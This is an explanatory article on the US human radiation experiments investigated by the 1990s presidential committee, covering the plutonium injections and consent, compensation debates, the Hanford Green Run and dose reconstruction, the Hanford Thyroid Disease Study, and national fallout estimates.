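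No agency had an index of human experiments, and many of the papers were in collections with no obvious connection to the subject. Hundreds of officials searched for them. At the Department of Defense, Harold Smith, who oversaw atomic energy matters, told those reporting possible experiments to "err on the side of inclusion" and leave the sorting until later. Many of the records they found concerned projects that had used radiation only for diagnosis or evaluation.

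By the end, the committee had hundreds of thousands of documents, which it made available to the public through the National Archives. It had identified nearly 4,000 experiments, more than a hundred times the number in the House report. Most were tracer studies, in which a doctor gives a patient a small amount of a radioactive substance and follows it through the body. ACHRE thought most of these studies were unlikely to have hurt anyone. The vast majority of the 4,000 experiments had never been secret, and the AEC had openly promoted the use of its radioactive materials in medicine. The higher count therefore does not mean that the House staff had missed thousands of scandals.

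The committee found only fragments of records for most of the experiments, usually without the subjects' names or doses. It could not judge the experiments one by one, so it chose case studies from eight categories, including experiments on children, prisoners and people near bomb tests.

### Records the committee could not find or check

Federal law lets agencies destroy old papers, and the committee assumed that agencies had routinely destroyed most of the missing ones. But agencies had often lost or destroyed their lists of destroyed papers, so nobody could be sure.

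The best-known loss of records came in 1973, when Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, ordered the destruction of most of the files on MKULTRA, a secret CIA programme of experiments on people. In 1995 the CIA searched the remaining files, interviewed people who had been involved, and concluded that it had probably not carried out or paid for radiation experiments as part of MKULTRA. ACHRE found no evidence to the contrary, but could do little checking of its own in the CIA's files. The CIA's conclusion may well be right, but the agency was judging itself on the few papers that survived its own director's order. In its report, the CIA conceded that the state of the records would probably leave the public with questions.

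The CIA could not find any record of its part in Defense Department panels that had discussed human experiments in secret. The Defense Department had lost or destroyed much of the archive of the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory and whole sections of the Army surgeon general's records. The health department could confirm that it had done classified research for the military, but not what kind or how much.

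The Veterans Administration had kept "confidential" files in case people sued over radiation. The Energy and Defense departments apparently knew of the arrangement, but none of the three agencies could establish what was in the files or who had been allowed to see them. Veterans who had made claims could not find out whether the government had held evidence that would have helped them.

### Why doctors injected patients with plutonium

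The plutonium injections left one of the fullest records, partly because the AEC had investigated them in 1974 and kept notes of its interviews. The *ACHRE Report*, the committee's final report, traces the injections to an accident. In August 1944 a vial burst at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and sprayed plutonium into the face and mouth of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist. The laboratory's health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped Mastick's stomach but had no way to tell how much plutonium was still in his body.

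Hempelmann and his colleagues were thinking of the women who had painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a point. Many had developed a disease of the jaw, and some had bone cancer. Plutonium also collects in bone, and hundreds of workers would soon be handling it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, authorised research on ways to detect plutonium in the body. He suggested that any human experiments this required be done elsewhere.

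The researchers hoped to work out what was in a worker's body from what came out of it. Suppose that on a given day after exposure, a person's urine contains a fraction f of the plutonium in his body. If chemists measure an amount E in that day's urine, the total in the body is roughly

B = E / f.

They could measure E in any worker, but to learn f they had to give someone a known amount and collect the urine. Until 1945 they had done this only with animals. In March 1945, models based on the animal results indicated that some Los Alamos workers might be near or above a body burden of 1 microgram. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with 1 to 10 micrograms.

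The first patient was Ebb Cade, at the Manhattan Project's hospital in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Nuclear Museum dates the injection to 10 April 1945 and gives his age as 55. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, gives it as 53. Cade received 4.7 micrograms of plutonium in a chemical form chosen to put as much as possible into his bones. The doctors collected his urine almost continuously for 42 days and then at intervals until the 89th day.

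On the first day, Cade's urine contained only 0.1 percent of the dose, or about 0.005 micrograms. Wright Langham, the Los Alamos chemist who analysed the samples, found this surprisingly low. The excretion rate also took much longer to level off than it did in rats. A mistake about the excreted fraction could greatly distort estimates of how much remained in the body. If the chemists had assumed 0.5 percent, the same sample would have led them to think Cade had less than 1 microgram in his body, when he had almost five times as much.

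Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected seventeen more patients with plutonium, eleven at the University of Rochester and three each at the universities of Chicago and California. Langham combined the results with measurements from exposed workers to build a model that laboratories almost everywhere have used since 1950 to monitor plutonium workers. Because workers mostly inhale plutonium, Langham had to assume that the body treats it the same way however it enters, and scientists later found that this is not always true. Radiation scientists still generally agree that the experiments were useful.

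The doses are harder to judge by the standards of the time, because the permitted body burden kept changing. When Cade was injected, the Manhattan Project's provisional limit was 5 micrograms, and his dose was just under it. Within weeks, the project lowered the limit to 1 microgram because of results from animal studies. In 1949, American, British and Canadian experts agreed on 0.1 micrograms.

Langham protested to the AEC that the limit of 0.1 micrograms, which experts from three countries had just recommended, was needlessly low and might add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings at Los Alamos. He had scientific arguments as well as financial ones. In January 1950 he and four other men met in Washington, where one of them, Shields Warren of the AEC, authorised a limit of 0.5 micrograms. They took no minutes. The limit was still in force in 1995, although scientists had changed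 the reasoning behind it. The workers it applied to had no means of knowing that the experts had recommended a limit five times stricter.

### Risk to the patients

The doctors had good reason to think that nobody would fall ill at once, and apparently nobody did. They worried about cancer, which might appear ten or twenty years later. One way to avoid that risk was to choose patients who would not live that long. The Chicago doctors gave the highest doses and used only terminally ill patients.

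The Rochester researchers left out patients with cancer because the disease might change how the body handled plutonium. Most of the patients they chose had serious chronic illnesses, and it is unclear how long anyone expected them to live. One man had Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands that doctors were just learning to treat with steroids. He received them and lived until 1984. A woman whose symptoms came mainly from poor nutrition seems to have improved with food and rest. By the House committee's count, seven of the eighteen people injected lived more than ten years afterward, and five lived more than twenty. Choosing healthier patients made the measurements more useful for protecting workers, but it also gave any cancer caused by the plutonium more time to develop.

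ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed any of the people injected with it. At least two survivors and one exhumed body had slight bone changes whose meaning was unclear. Cade died of heart failure in 1953.

### What the patients were told

In its 1974 inquiry, the AEC searched the medical charts for evidence of consent. Two of the eighteen charts had disappeared, and fifteen contained no record of consent. The one chart that did belonged to the only patient injected after Carroll Wilson set the AEC's conditions for such experiments in April 1947.

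That patient was Elmer Allen, in California. Two physicians certified that they had told him the procedure was experimental and that he had agreed to it. ACHRE doubted that they had told him it could not help him, because an official later told Allen's own doctor that the follow-up was connected with his treatment. The other Californians included Albert Stevens and a boy with bone cancer, whose flight from Australia for medical treatment had been front-page news in San Francisco. A 1946 letter indicates that doctors there would probably give some of the injections without the patient's knowledge, and describes this as the hospital's normal practice.

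A physician at Oak Ridge who said he had injected Cade reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people". This was at least a partial disclosure, but it implied that the patients might benefit when there was no chance they would.

The AEC considered the evidence about Rochester inconclusive. ACHRE had more documents, including papers on seminars and follow-up studies in which staff discussed concealing the experiments from the subjects. It concluded that none of the Rochester plutonium patients had known about the experiments or agreed to them. The notes to the *ACHRE Report* also quote a 1955 letter in which Hempelmann, by then a professor at Rochester, suggested that researchers pose as life insurance agents to examine former AEC workers.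 He remarked that it was harder to find an excuse to examine workers than patients "treated for something or other at a hospital".

The deception continued in 1973, when the AEC's Argonne laboratory traced three survivors and brought them in for tests without telling two of them why. Officials who wanted to examine the remains of dead patients told their families that the study concerned past medical treatment. The survivors learned of the plutonium only in 1974.

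The House report had explained the lack of consent by saying that even the word "plutonium" was secret during the war, but the files ACHRE obtained do not support this as a full explanation. Doctors could have withheld the name of the metal and still told a patient that the injection was an experiment that would do him no good. Most of the injections also came after August 1945, when the bomb was no longer a secret, and the AEC hid them in 1947 because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

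Some of the science had been public for years. A 1951 volume of the Manhattan Project's published history included a paper on the distribution and excretion of plutonium. Langham mentioned fifteen human subjects at an open conference in 1956, and in 1962 he wrote in the journal *Health Physics* about the Los Alamos laboratory's experience with plutonium in people. Specialists could learn how fast people excreted plutonium well before outsiders could learn how the doctors had treated the patients.

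### Other experiments on people

Most of the figures below come from the 1986 House report, with additions and corrections from the inquiries of the 1990s.

| Place and date | People | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester, from 1944 | 5 cancer patients | Injected four with polonium; the fifth drank it |
| Rochester, 1946–47 | 6 patients | Injected uranium to find the dose that began to injure the kidneys |
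| Vanderbilt University, late 1940s | About 800 pregnant women | Gave them radioactive iron |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, 1953–57 | 11 dying patients | Injected uranium |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 1961–65 | 20 people aged 63 to 83 | Injected or fed them radium or thorium |
| University of Chicago and Argonne, 1961–63 | 102 people | Fed them real or simulated fallout, or solutions of its components |
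| Los Alamos, 1960s | 57 adults | Fed them microscopic radioactive spheres |
| Oregon and Washington state prisons, 1963–71 | 131 inmates | X-rayed their testicles to study fertility |

The polonium study differs from the other Rochester experiments because the patients apparently volunteered after doctors described the problem to them. Polonium was not yet classified, so the doctors may even have named it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) could not reconcile this with what it knew of the other injections, but the study does show that patients in wartime would sometimes agree to such research if asked.

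The uranium experiments were more dangerous than the plutonium ones. The Rochester researchers meant to cause slight, measurable kidney damage, and reportedly did so in the sixth patient. The Boston doctors gave doses at least as high. They wanted to know whether uranium would collect in brain tumours, while Oak Ridge wanted data for its safety standards. At least three of the Boston patients had damaged kidneys when they died. One was an accident victim who had arrived unconscious and was never identified, so neither he nor a relative could have consented.

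Fear of lawsuits deprived the irradiated prisoners of medical care. The government had planned to check their health, but according to the House report, it dropped the plan in 1976 at the request of the U.S. Attorney in Portland, after several prisoners had sued.

The committee also considered groups that the government had exposed to radiation and studied without running a conventional experiment. The worst case was that of the uranium miners of the western United States. Radon, a radioactive gas, built up in the mines to levels that officials knew were hazardous. The government studied the miners' health but did not adequately warn them or require the mines to be properly ventilated, and at least several hundred died of lung cancer.

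### How the committee judged the past

Doctors in the 1940s often used patients in research without telling them, so the committee would have had to excuse almost everything if it had applied only the habits of the time. But critics could have called its judgments unfair if it had applied only the rules of 1995, because the people it was judging had worked under different ones.

The inquiry judged past conduct by three kinds of standard: basic moral principles that apply in any period, the policies of government agencies at the time, and the rules of professional ethics that doctors then widely accepted. An act that broke an agency's own policy was hard to defend as a product of its time. The Boston experiment seems to be an example, because it began about six years after Wilson had required a reasonable hope of benefit to the patient.

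The committee judged the plutonium injections mainly by basic principles. It held that the doctors and officials had deceived people and used them merely as a means to other people's ends, with no acceptable justification. It accepted that the experiments were meant to serve national security and keep workers safe, and that the results still protected workers in the nuclear industry. But it saw no reason why the researchers could not have asked for volunteers, since members of the public had written to the AEC offering themselves. It also rejected the idea that dying patients have less claim to respect because they will not live to suffer the harm.

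Some people involved in the experiments saw the problem at the time, which weakens the usual objection that judging the experiments applies modern principles to an earlier period. Joseph Hamilton, who had run the California injections, warned Shields Warren in 1950 that experiments on people might have "a little of the Buchenwald touch". In 1947, the AEC's declassification staff also plainly expected the public to disapprove. The objection is stronger for a hospital doctor who gave a harmless tracer and had never heard of the AEC's rules, which reached few researchers.

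One member did not share the committee's interpretation of the evidence about the injections. For research in general, the committee called officials and investigators blameworthy for having no protections in place for experiments that could not have helped the patient, and less blameworthy when the experiments might have helped. It also credited researchers with substantial success in keeping risks low, especially in work with radioactive tracers.

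### Apologies, compensation and the charge of leniency

The committee made eighteen recommendations. The most contested concerned money. It wanted the government to apologise personally to some subjects or their next of kin, and to pay them, in either of two situations:

- officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and this had prevented people from pursuing a grievance;
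- the experiment had physically injured the subject, and either it had offered no prospect of medical benefit or doctors had presented a controversial treatment as standard.

AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a news summary, indicates that people used without their knowledge would also receive an apology, but would receive money only if they met one of these conditions. The committee separately asked Congress to consider paying every miner who developed lung cancer after a minimum period underground, such as a year, without requiring proof of a particular exposure.

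Critics called the committee too lenient, both on individuals and on compensation. In its conclusion about the plutonium injections, the committee held the Manhattan Project, the AEC, "the responsible officials" and the doctors accountable for moral wrongs, but did not say how much blame any one of them deserved. This was mild, given that the committee had their letters. However, much of the evidence about consent came from what a few participants had said in 1974 about events almost thirty years earlier. That was enough for a finding about a hospital, but weak support for condemning a particular doctor who might no longer be alive to answer.

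The complaint about compensation is stronger, because a person seeking to qualify through injury had to show that an experiment had caused it. The committee had found that names and doses were usually missing, and even with eighteen well-documented patients it could not say whether plutonium had harmed anyone. A subject's claim could therefore fail because the government had kept poor records. The committee dropped the need to prove a dose for the miners, but did not give the subjects of experiments similar relief.

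The committee recommended a narrow compensation scheme, though its rule on secrecy partly made up for this. Under that rule, the families of people injected with plutonium could qualify without proving any illness, because the AEC had hidden the injections to avoid lawsuits. But the committee thought that such concealment had denied people redress in only a few instances. It defended the narrow scheme on the grounds that most of the experiments were low-risk tracer studies that had probably hurt nobody. That argument will not satisfy anyone who thinks people used without their consent deserve compensation whether or not they were physically harmed.

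### Whether secrecy did more damage than the radiation

The committee's best-known conclusion, as AIP quotes it, is that the physical harm from the radiation was "probably less than the damage" done to individuals, communities and the government by the initial secrecy and later failures to deal honestly with the public.

The sentence applies only to "the information that is available", which is an important limit. The executive summary makes a similar but more cautious and narrower claim, that the greatest harm from past experiments and deliberate releases "may be" the distrust they created. Neither claim can reasonably apply to the uranium miners, who died in large numbers from a hazard that officials understood.

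The committee found several experiments in which patients died soon after receiving large doses of radiation. It also found tracer studies that had raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable in 1995. There had also been several hundred deliberate releases of radiation, and the committee thought direct harm to the public was unlikely from those for which someone had estimated the doses. It did not extend that conclusion to the rest. The public had been asking about the releases for more than a decade, but some of the information came out only during the committee's inquiry.

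The committee's comparison of distrust and cancer is also a judgment, because it did not try to measure them on a common scale. Its argument is plausible because most of the doses were small, while the deception affected everyone who later wondered what officials had done to them. But a low estimate of physical harm depends on records that the same secrecy helped make incomplete.

### Research in the 1990s

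The committee also wanted to know whether similar things could still happen, so it reviewed each agency's rules and carried out two studies of research then under way.

In the first, the committee examined documents from federally funded projects at institutions around the country, some involving radiation and some not. These were the documents that each institution's own review board had seen. The committee looked at whether they explained the risks, whether people could freely refuse, and how researchers chose their subjects. Most of the studies with minimal risk had no problems or only small ones. Some riskier studies had excellent consent forms, but others had serious deficiencies. Their forms exaggerated the likely benefits, said too little about the effects on a patient's life and finances, or were too hard for ordinary readers to understand. The committee found no difference between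 radiation research and other kinds.

Jay Katz, a committee member, reviewed proposals separately, and his review supported these results. But ACHRE stressed that it had judged the projects only by their documents. A doctor's explanation to a patient could have been better or worse than the form.

For the second study, interviewers asked nearly 1,900 outpatients at private and federal hospitals whether they had taken part in research and why they had agreed or refused. Few had felt pressured, and some had refused, which suggests that they had a real choice. However, some seriously ill patients expected too much from the research, and some did not realise that a doctor running a study has aims beyond treating them. The study left out inpatients, the group from which the subjects of the plutonium injections had come and probably the least able to refuse.

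Consent had improved a great deal since the 1940s, but the confusion between treatment and research had survived in a milder form. The committee worried more about the rules on secrecy. Agencies could still conduct secret research on people, and could waive consent under some conditions. Existing environmental law also still allowed them to release radiation secretly.

The committee recommended safeguards for secret experiments and secret releases into the environment, but not a complete ban on either. It said that nobody should be able to waive consent in classified research, and that a panel of outside experts and ordinary citizens with security clearances should approve each secret experiment or release beforehand. For releases, it also wanted an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency to oversee secret programmes, and officials to keep records so that the public could have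 a full account as early as security allowed.

A panel of reviewers with security clearances, working at the time, could have stopped the plutonium injections, which no later inquiry could do. But the government would have decided who received a clearance, and the members could not have published what they saw. Outsiders would still have needed the records, years later, to judge whether the panel had done its job.

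## How opened records are turned into estimates of exposure

A document can show that a plant released radioactive iodine without showing how much of it reached anyone. Scientists use dose reconstruction to estimate how much radiation people received, combining records of past releases with information about weather, farming and diet. One of the fullest American examples concerns the Hanford plutonium works. The Green Run, a single night's release there in December 1949, shows how the calculation begins.

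### The Green Run

After detecting debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb in September 1949, the Air Force needed to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases that an aircraft might detect. But on test flights at Hanford, instruments had detected the gases only within two miles of the plant, because the plant was capturing so much of them. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed in October to release more gas.

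Hanford irradiated uranium fuel in reactors and then dissolved it in acid to extract the plutonium. Irradiation also produces iodine-131, which bubbles out as a gas when the fuel dissolves. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so operators could get rid of nearly all of it by waiting. The fraction left after t days is

(1/2)^(t/8).

By 1949 operators commonly let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days. After 90 days, 0.04 percent of the iodine is left. For the Green Run they waited only 16 days, or two half-lives, which left 25 percent, about 600 times as much. They also turned off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine from the gas. Together, the two changes would have made the release about 6,000 times larger than normal for the same fuel.

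In the early hours of 3 December, the stack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The planners had wanted weather that would keep the plume off the ground, but Jack Healy, a radiation safety scientist at Hanford, decided to go ahead without it. The plume hung over the area for several days before a storm carried it away. Some readings on vegetation were 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over the long term.

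Herbert Parker, by then Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Neither he nor the planners knew that people take in most of their iodine-131 through milk from cows that have eaten contaminated grass. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. The intelligence benefit is doubtful, since the Green Run does not appear in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work.

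The public learned of the Green Run in 1986, about 36 years after it took place. In response to residents' requests, some made under FOIA, DOE released thousands of pages about Hanford, including two routine reports that described the run. The fullest account, which Healy and a colleague had written in 1950, came out in stages as requesters and later the presidential committee pressed for more of it.

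The same papers disclosed that Hanford's ordinary operations had released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run. The government had wanted plutonium quickly, and the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* explains that operators had dissolved fuel after only a few days of cooling.

### From the stack to the thyroid

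DOE hired Battelle, which ran the Pacific Northwest Laboratories, to estimate people's exposure. Many residents did not trust a study that DOE paid for and directed, so an independent panel began overseeing the work in 1988. Research deans at universities in Washington and Oregon chose most of the panel's technical members, and the states and Native American tribes also had representatives on it. In the early 1990s the funding moved from DOE to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

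The panel's summary, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Radiation Dose Estimates from Hanford Radioactive Material Releases* (1994), describes a chain of computer models. In simplified form, the dose from milk is a product:

dose = iodine released × share landing on the pasture × share passing into the milk × milk drunk × dose per unit swallowed.

The estimate of how much iodine Hanford released depended more on formerly secret documents than the other parts of the exposure calculation did. Hanford could not reliably measure iodine in its stacks during the early years, so analysts calculated the releases. They used a reactor's power and fuel load to work out how much iodine it had made, and the fuel's cooling time to work out how much was left when the fuel was dissolved. *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944--1947* lists the sources of these figures, which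 were daily reactor reports and logs of the fuel that went through the separation plants. Officials had kept production records like these secret to hide Hanford's plutonium output.

*Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, an outside review by the National Research Council, called the logs "comprehensive and complete". Their accuracy mattered because an eight-day error in a cooling time would double or halve the estimated release. To allow for gaps, the analysts generated 100 plausible hour-by-hour histories of the releases and calculated their averages and ranges, according to the Pacific Northwest Lab's *Iodine-131 releases from the Hanford Site, 1944--1947*.

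A second model used weather observations to estimate how much iodine was in the air and on the ground each day at more than 2,000 places across 75,000 square miles. Hanford released about 555,000 curies of iodine in 1945, and the model estimated that about 260,000 of them settled on the ground within this area. The rest decayed in the air or blew farther away.

The third model estimated how iodine moved from the ground into grass, cows and milk. Iodine-131 decays while hay is stored, so people whose cows ate stored feed received about a fifth of the dose of those whose cows grazed. Hanford's scientists did not recognise milk as a possible route of exposure until the mid-1950s and had not tested it during the years of the largest releases, so no archive contains those measurements.

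The last model calculated doses to people. The thyroid, a small gland in the neck, collects iodine, and young children receive a higher dose than adults from the same exposure. The analysts used a range of milk consumption, from none to more than a quart a day, because few people could say how much they had drunk as children 45 years earlier. They adjusted a 1977 government survey to represent the typical diet of 1945. They estimated that people who drank contaminated milk received a dose 10 to 100 times as high from the milk as from breathing iodine.

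Scientists estimate the risk from a dose by multiplying it by the rate of illness per unit of dose in another exposed population, such as survivors of the atomic bombings. This adds another uncertainty, because the survivors received their radiation from outside the body and within seconds.

### How the uncertainty grows

Each multiplication adds error, but some of the errors cancel. Suppose five terms are each uncertain by a factor of two, and their errors are independent. The result is then probably uncertain by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. It would be wrong by a factor of 2^5, or 32, if every error went the same way, but that is very unlikely. The uncertainty in the Hanford results is similar. For most groups, the panel gave a range from about one-fifth of the central estimate to five times it, and thought a typical person's true dose had a 90 percent chance of being within that range.

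The largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 30 to 70 percent of the total, was how much swallowed iodine the body takes up. For families with a cow on pasture, the next largest was how much iodine a cow passes into her milk. Declassified records had given the analysts a good estimate of the release, but most of the remaining uncertainty was about the biology of cows and people, which they could not have resolved by opening more secret files.

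Estimating doses from radiation outside the body takes fewer steps than estimating internal doses, and the results are less uncertain. *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*, a study of people near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, cites estimates for the Nevada tests. Converted to 90 percent ranges, those estimates are uncertain by a factor of about two for external doses and three to five for internal doses. The uncertainty is greater at Semipalatinsk, where too little is known about how and when the original measurements were taken.

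Outsiders also had trouble checking the Hanford calculations. Some panel members had security clearances and could read papers that were still classified. They wanted DOE to declassify everything the project used. DOE agreed, but the process was slow. Even public reports could be hard to review. In the National Research Council's *Overall Impressions*, reviewers of two dose reports complained that crucial material was in other documents, so they had to accept "a great deal on trust".

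### What the government conceded in 1990

The panel's first estimates came out in July 1990. The day before, Energy Secretary James Watkins conceded that the doses had been large enough to make people ill. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tells of ‘40s Radiation in Northwest* described this as the first official acknowledgement that Hanford's radiation could have affected people's health. Watkins said some residents might have received as much as 3,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). He did not know how many people had become ill.

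Four years later, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project had changed its estimates considerably.

| Estimate for 1945 | Published in 1990 | Published in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 released | 340,000 curies | 555,000 curies |
| Infant near Eltopia, close to Hanford; cow on pasture | 374 rad (54 to 2,333) | 143 rad (29 to 700) |
| Infant at Ritzville, farther away; cow on stored feed | 0.23 rad (0.029 to 1.7) | 1.8 rad (0.34 to 8.3) |

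The estimated release rose by more than 60 percent, but the estimated dose near the plant fell by more than half. The analysts had found that less iodine landed near Hanford and more farther away, and they had better information about what cows ate. The estimate for Ritzville changed the most in proportion, almost eightfold, and its new central value was just outside the old range. Such ranges account only for the uncertainties the analysts have thought of.

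The 1994 figures also indicate that the Green Run exposed people to far less radiation than the routine releases of 1945. The Green Run accounted for nearly all of the roughly 8,700 curies released in 1949. For an adult with a cow on pasture at the most exposed place, the central estimate of the dose is about 20 rad for 1945 and 0.11 rad for 1949. The dose fell more steeply than the release, probably because the Green Run took place in December, when cows had little fresh grass to eat. Residents had good reason to be angry that officials had released the iodine deliberately and in secret, but if radiation from Hanford made people ill, the 1945 releases are much more likely to be the cause.

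### The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study

In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether Hanford's iodine had increased thyroid disease. The CDC managed it, and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle did the research. According to the CDC's *A Guide to the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, the researchers started with 5,199 birth records from 1940 to 1946 in seven counties, some heavily exposed and others hardly at all. They traced 94 percent of the people in those records, and 3,440 took part fully.

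Two thyroid specialists examined each participant separately, without knowing the person's dose. Participants also had an ultrasound scan and blood tests. Interviewers asked a parent of each participant, usually the mother, where the participant had lived as a child and how much milk they had drunk. The researchers entered the answers into the Hanford dose models. The average estimated dose was about 18 rad, and the highest was about 284 rad.

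The researchers then looked at whether thyroid disease became more common as the dose rose, which is called a dose-response relationship. They compared participants with one another because rates of thyroid disease vary by region and depend heavily on how carefully doctors look for it. Ultrasound finds many lumps that an ordinary examination would miss, so comparing these participants with unscreened people elsewhere would have been misleading.

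The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study found no dose-response relationship for any thyroid disease. For example, about 11 percent of the women with the lowest doses had benign thyroid nodules, as did about 11 percent of those with the highest. CDC released a draft in 1999, and *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002) reached the same conclusion. The results appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in December 2004 (Health Physics Society, *Society News Archive*, 2004).

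### What the negative result shows

The researchers announced the draft findings with great confidence, and many residents were outraged. CDC asked the National Research Council to examine the work. The council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* praised the choice of participants and the medical examinations. But it concluded that the researchers had underestimated the uncertainty in the doses and had therefore overstated, perhaps substantially, the study's ability to detect an effect.

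Random errors in dose can hide a real relationship. If a mother wrongly remembers that her child drank a lot of milk, the study counts a lightly exposed person as heavily exposed. Enough mistakes of this kind make the high-dose and low-dose groups look alike. In the simplest case,

observed slope = true slope × T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of the true doses and E the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half the effect disappears.

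Such errors were probably common. The researchers had no parent or other relative to interview for 38 percent of the participants, and about a quarter of the interviews were with someone other than the mother. Errors of another kind, such as giving everyone in a group the group's average dose, do not weaken the relationship in the same way. The researchers had assumed that all their errors were of this second kind.

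The reviewers also noticed that thyroid disease was more common in the counties with less fallout. An unrelated cause of disease in those counties could have hidden an effect of radiation. The reviewers asked the researchers to allow for geography and to publish the range of risks that would fit their data.

Thyroid cancer was the hardest disease to study because it is rare. Under their assumptions, the researchers should have expected about 34 cases, including 19 that would have occurred without any radiation from Hanford. They found 20, and had dose estimates for only 14. The total is much closer to 19 than to 34, which suggests a small effect or none, but the 19 was itself an estimate, and 20 cases are too few to be conclusive.

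For the final report, the researchers ran analyses that allowed for uncertain doses, and others that used only where people had lived or how much milk they had drunk. They still found no effect. CDC described the result more cautiously than the researchers had in 1999. It said the result did not prove Hanford's radiation was harmless, but any increase in risk was probably too small for the best available methods to detect.

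This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it is close to the National Research Council's conclusion that the data rule out a large effect but not a small one. The finding cannot establish whether Hanford caused a particular person's illness, and an increase too small for a study of 3,440 people to detect could still have harmed some of the many others who were exposed.

Because the methods of the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study were public, its critics could dispute the calculations as well as the conclusion. *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, an article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a campaign group, credits a scientist named Hoffman with explaining the statistics to residents so that they could question the researchers themselves. Two campaigners took CDC a protest letter signed by more than 22 representatives of citizens' groups. In February 2007 the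 Health Physics Society's journal published "An Alternative View of the Findings" by F. Owen Hoffman and four co-authors.

In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had foreseen that many residents would reject a reassuring result. It had heard from Tom Bailie, a farmer who pointed on a map to a "death mile" near Hanford where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. The committee doubted that any federally funded study could convince people like him, and thought secrecy had deprived them of a source of reassurance.

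Studies elsewhere suggest that the Hanford researchers were right to look for an effect. Children exposed to fallout from the Nevada tests had more thyroid tumours (cancers and some benign growths combined), and the reviewers thought the Hanford results were probably compatible with this, given the uncertainties. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, thyroid cancer increased greatly among exposed children, whose doses were higher and much better documented. *I-131 Dose Response for Incident Thyroid Cancers in Ukraine* is based on radioactivity measurements that scientists took within two months of the accident. Nobody took such measurements of the children living around Hanford in 1945.

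Small populations make results hard to interpret even when the public knows about an accident from the start. In 1957, a reactor fire at Windscale in England released iodine-131. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* reports no detectable increase among people exposed as young children in the most contaminated parts of Cumbria, although an earlier calculation had tentatively predicted about eight extra cases. With so few cases expected, the researchers could not be sure why they found no increase.

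### National fallout and delays in publication

Fallout from the Nevada weapons tests of the 1950s reached far more people than Hanford's iodine did. In 1983 Congress ordered an estimate of the public's exposure to iodine-131 from these tests, and the National Cancer Institute published one in 1997. Its scientists relied mainly on readings from sticky film that the government had set out at 40 to 95 places around the country to catch falling particles. They used these readings to estimate how much iodine had landed in each of more than 3,000 counties, then followed it through pasture and milk much as the Hanford project had.

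The institute also estimated that the iodine could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. The range is wide because the calculation involved many uncertain steps. Congress waited fourteen years for the study it had requested. By then the youngest children exposed to the 1950s tests were nearly forty, and anyone who wanted to tell a doctor about the exposure had lost more than a decade.

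The next study, by the CDC and the National Cancer Institute, was also slow to appear. It covered several radioactive substances and included tests by other countries. According to the Associated Press' *Report Links Nuclear Tests, Cancer*, the draft concluded that fallout had exposed virtually everyone in the United States and estimated that 11,000 people had died of related cancers. The draft became public in March 2002, but the agencies had still not formally published it by February 2003. The National Research Council then urged them to publish without waiting for a recalculation of the iodine doses, which it did not expect to change the main results much.

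The average risk across the country was small. The estimated toll among the 3.8 million Americans born in 1951, who were young children during the heaviest fallout, was about 1,000 extra deaths from cancer, or one in every 3,800 people. Smoking was expected to kill about 250,000 of the same group. This average hides large differences, because a child who drank fresh milk in a county where rain had brought down fallout could have received far more radiation than one who drank little milk in a dry place.

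### Trinity and the search at Los Alamos

The national studies of the 1990s did not cover the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. From 1999 to 2010, CDC searched the files of the Los Alamos laboratory, including classified ones, for evidence of what had escaped from the site. Its final report found that earlier assessments of Trinity had left out the radioactivity people took in with air, water and food. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the test had caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico, mostly of the thyroid.

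*Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) maps fallout across the whole country from 93 Nevada tests and from Trinity, which neither of the projects above mapped nationwide. The team took the place, time, yield and cloud height of each test from public government reports. For the weather, they used a reconstruction that a European forecasting centre had extended back to 1940 only in March 2023. Their model released nine million simulated particles into the winds after each explosion and recorded where they landed over the next ten days.

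They calculated that Trinity's fallout reached 46 of the 48 contiguous states, all except Washington and Oregon. Weather observations from 1945 are sparse, so they repeated the calculation with ten slightly different versions of the weather. Fallout reached 46 states in six of these runs and 45 in the other four. Factories in Indiana and Iowa also produced contaminated strawboard for packing X-ray film in 1945, which is some physical evidence of long-range fallout.

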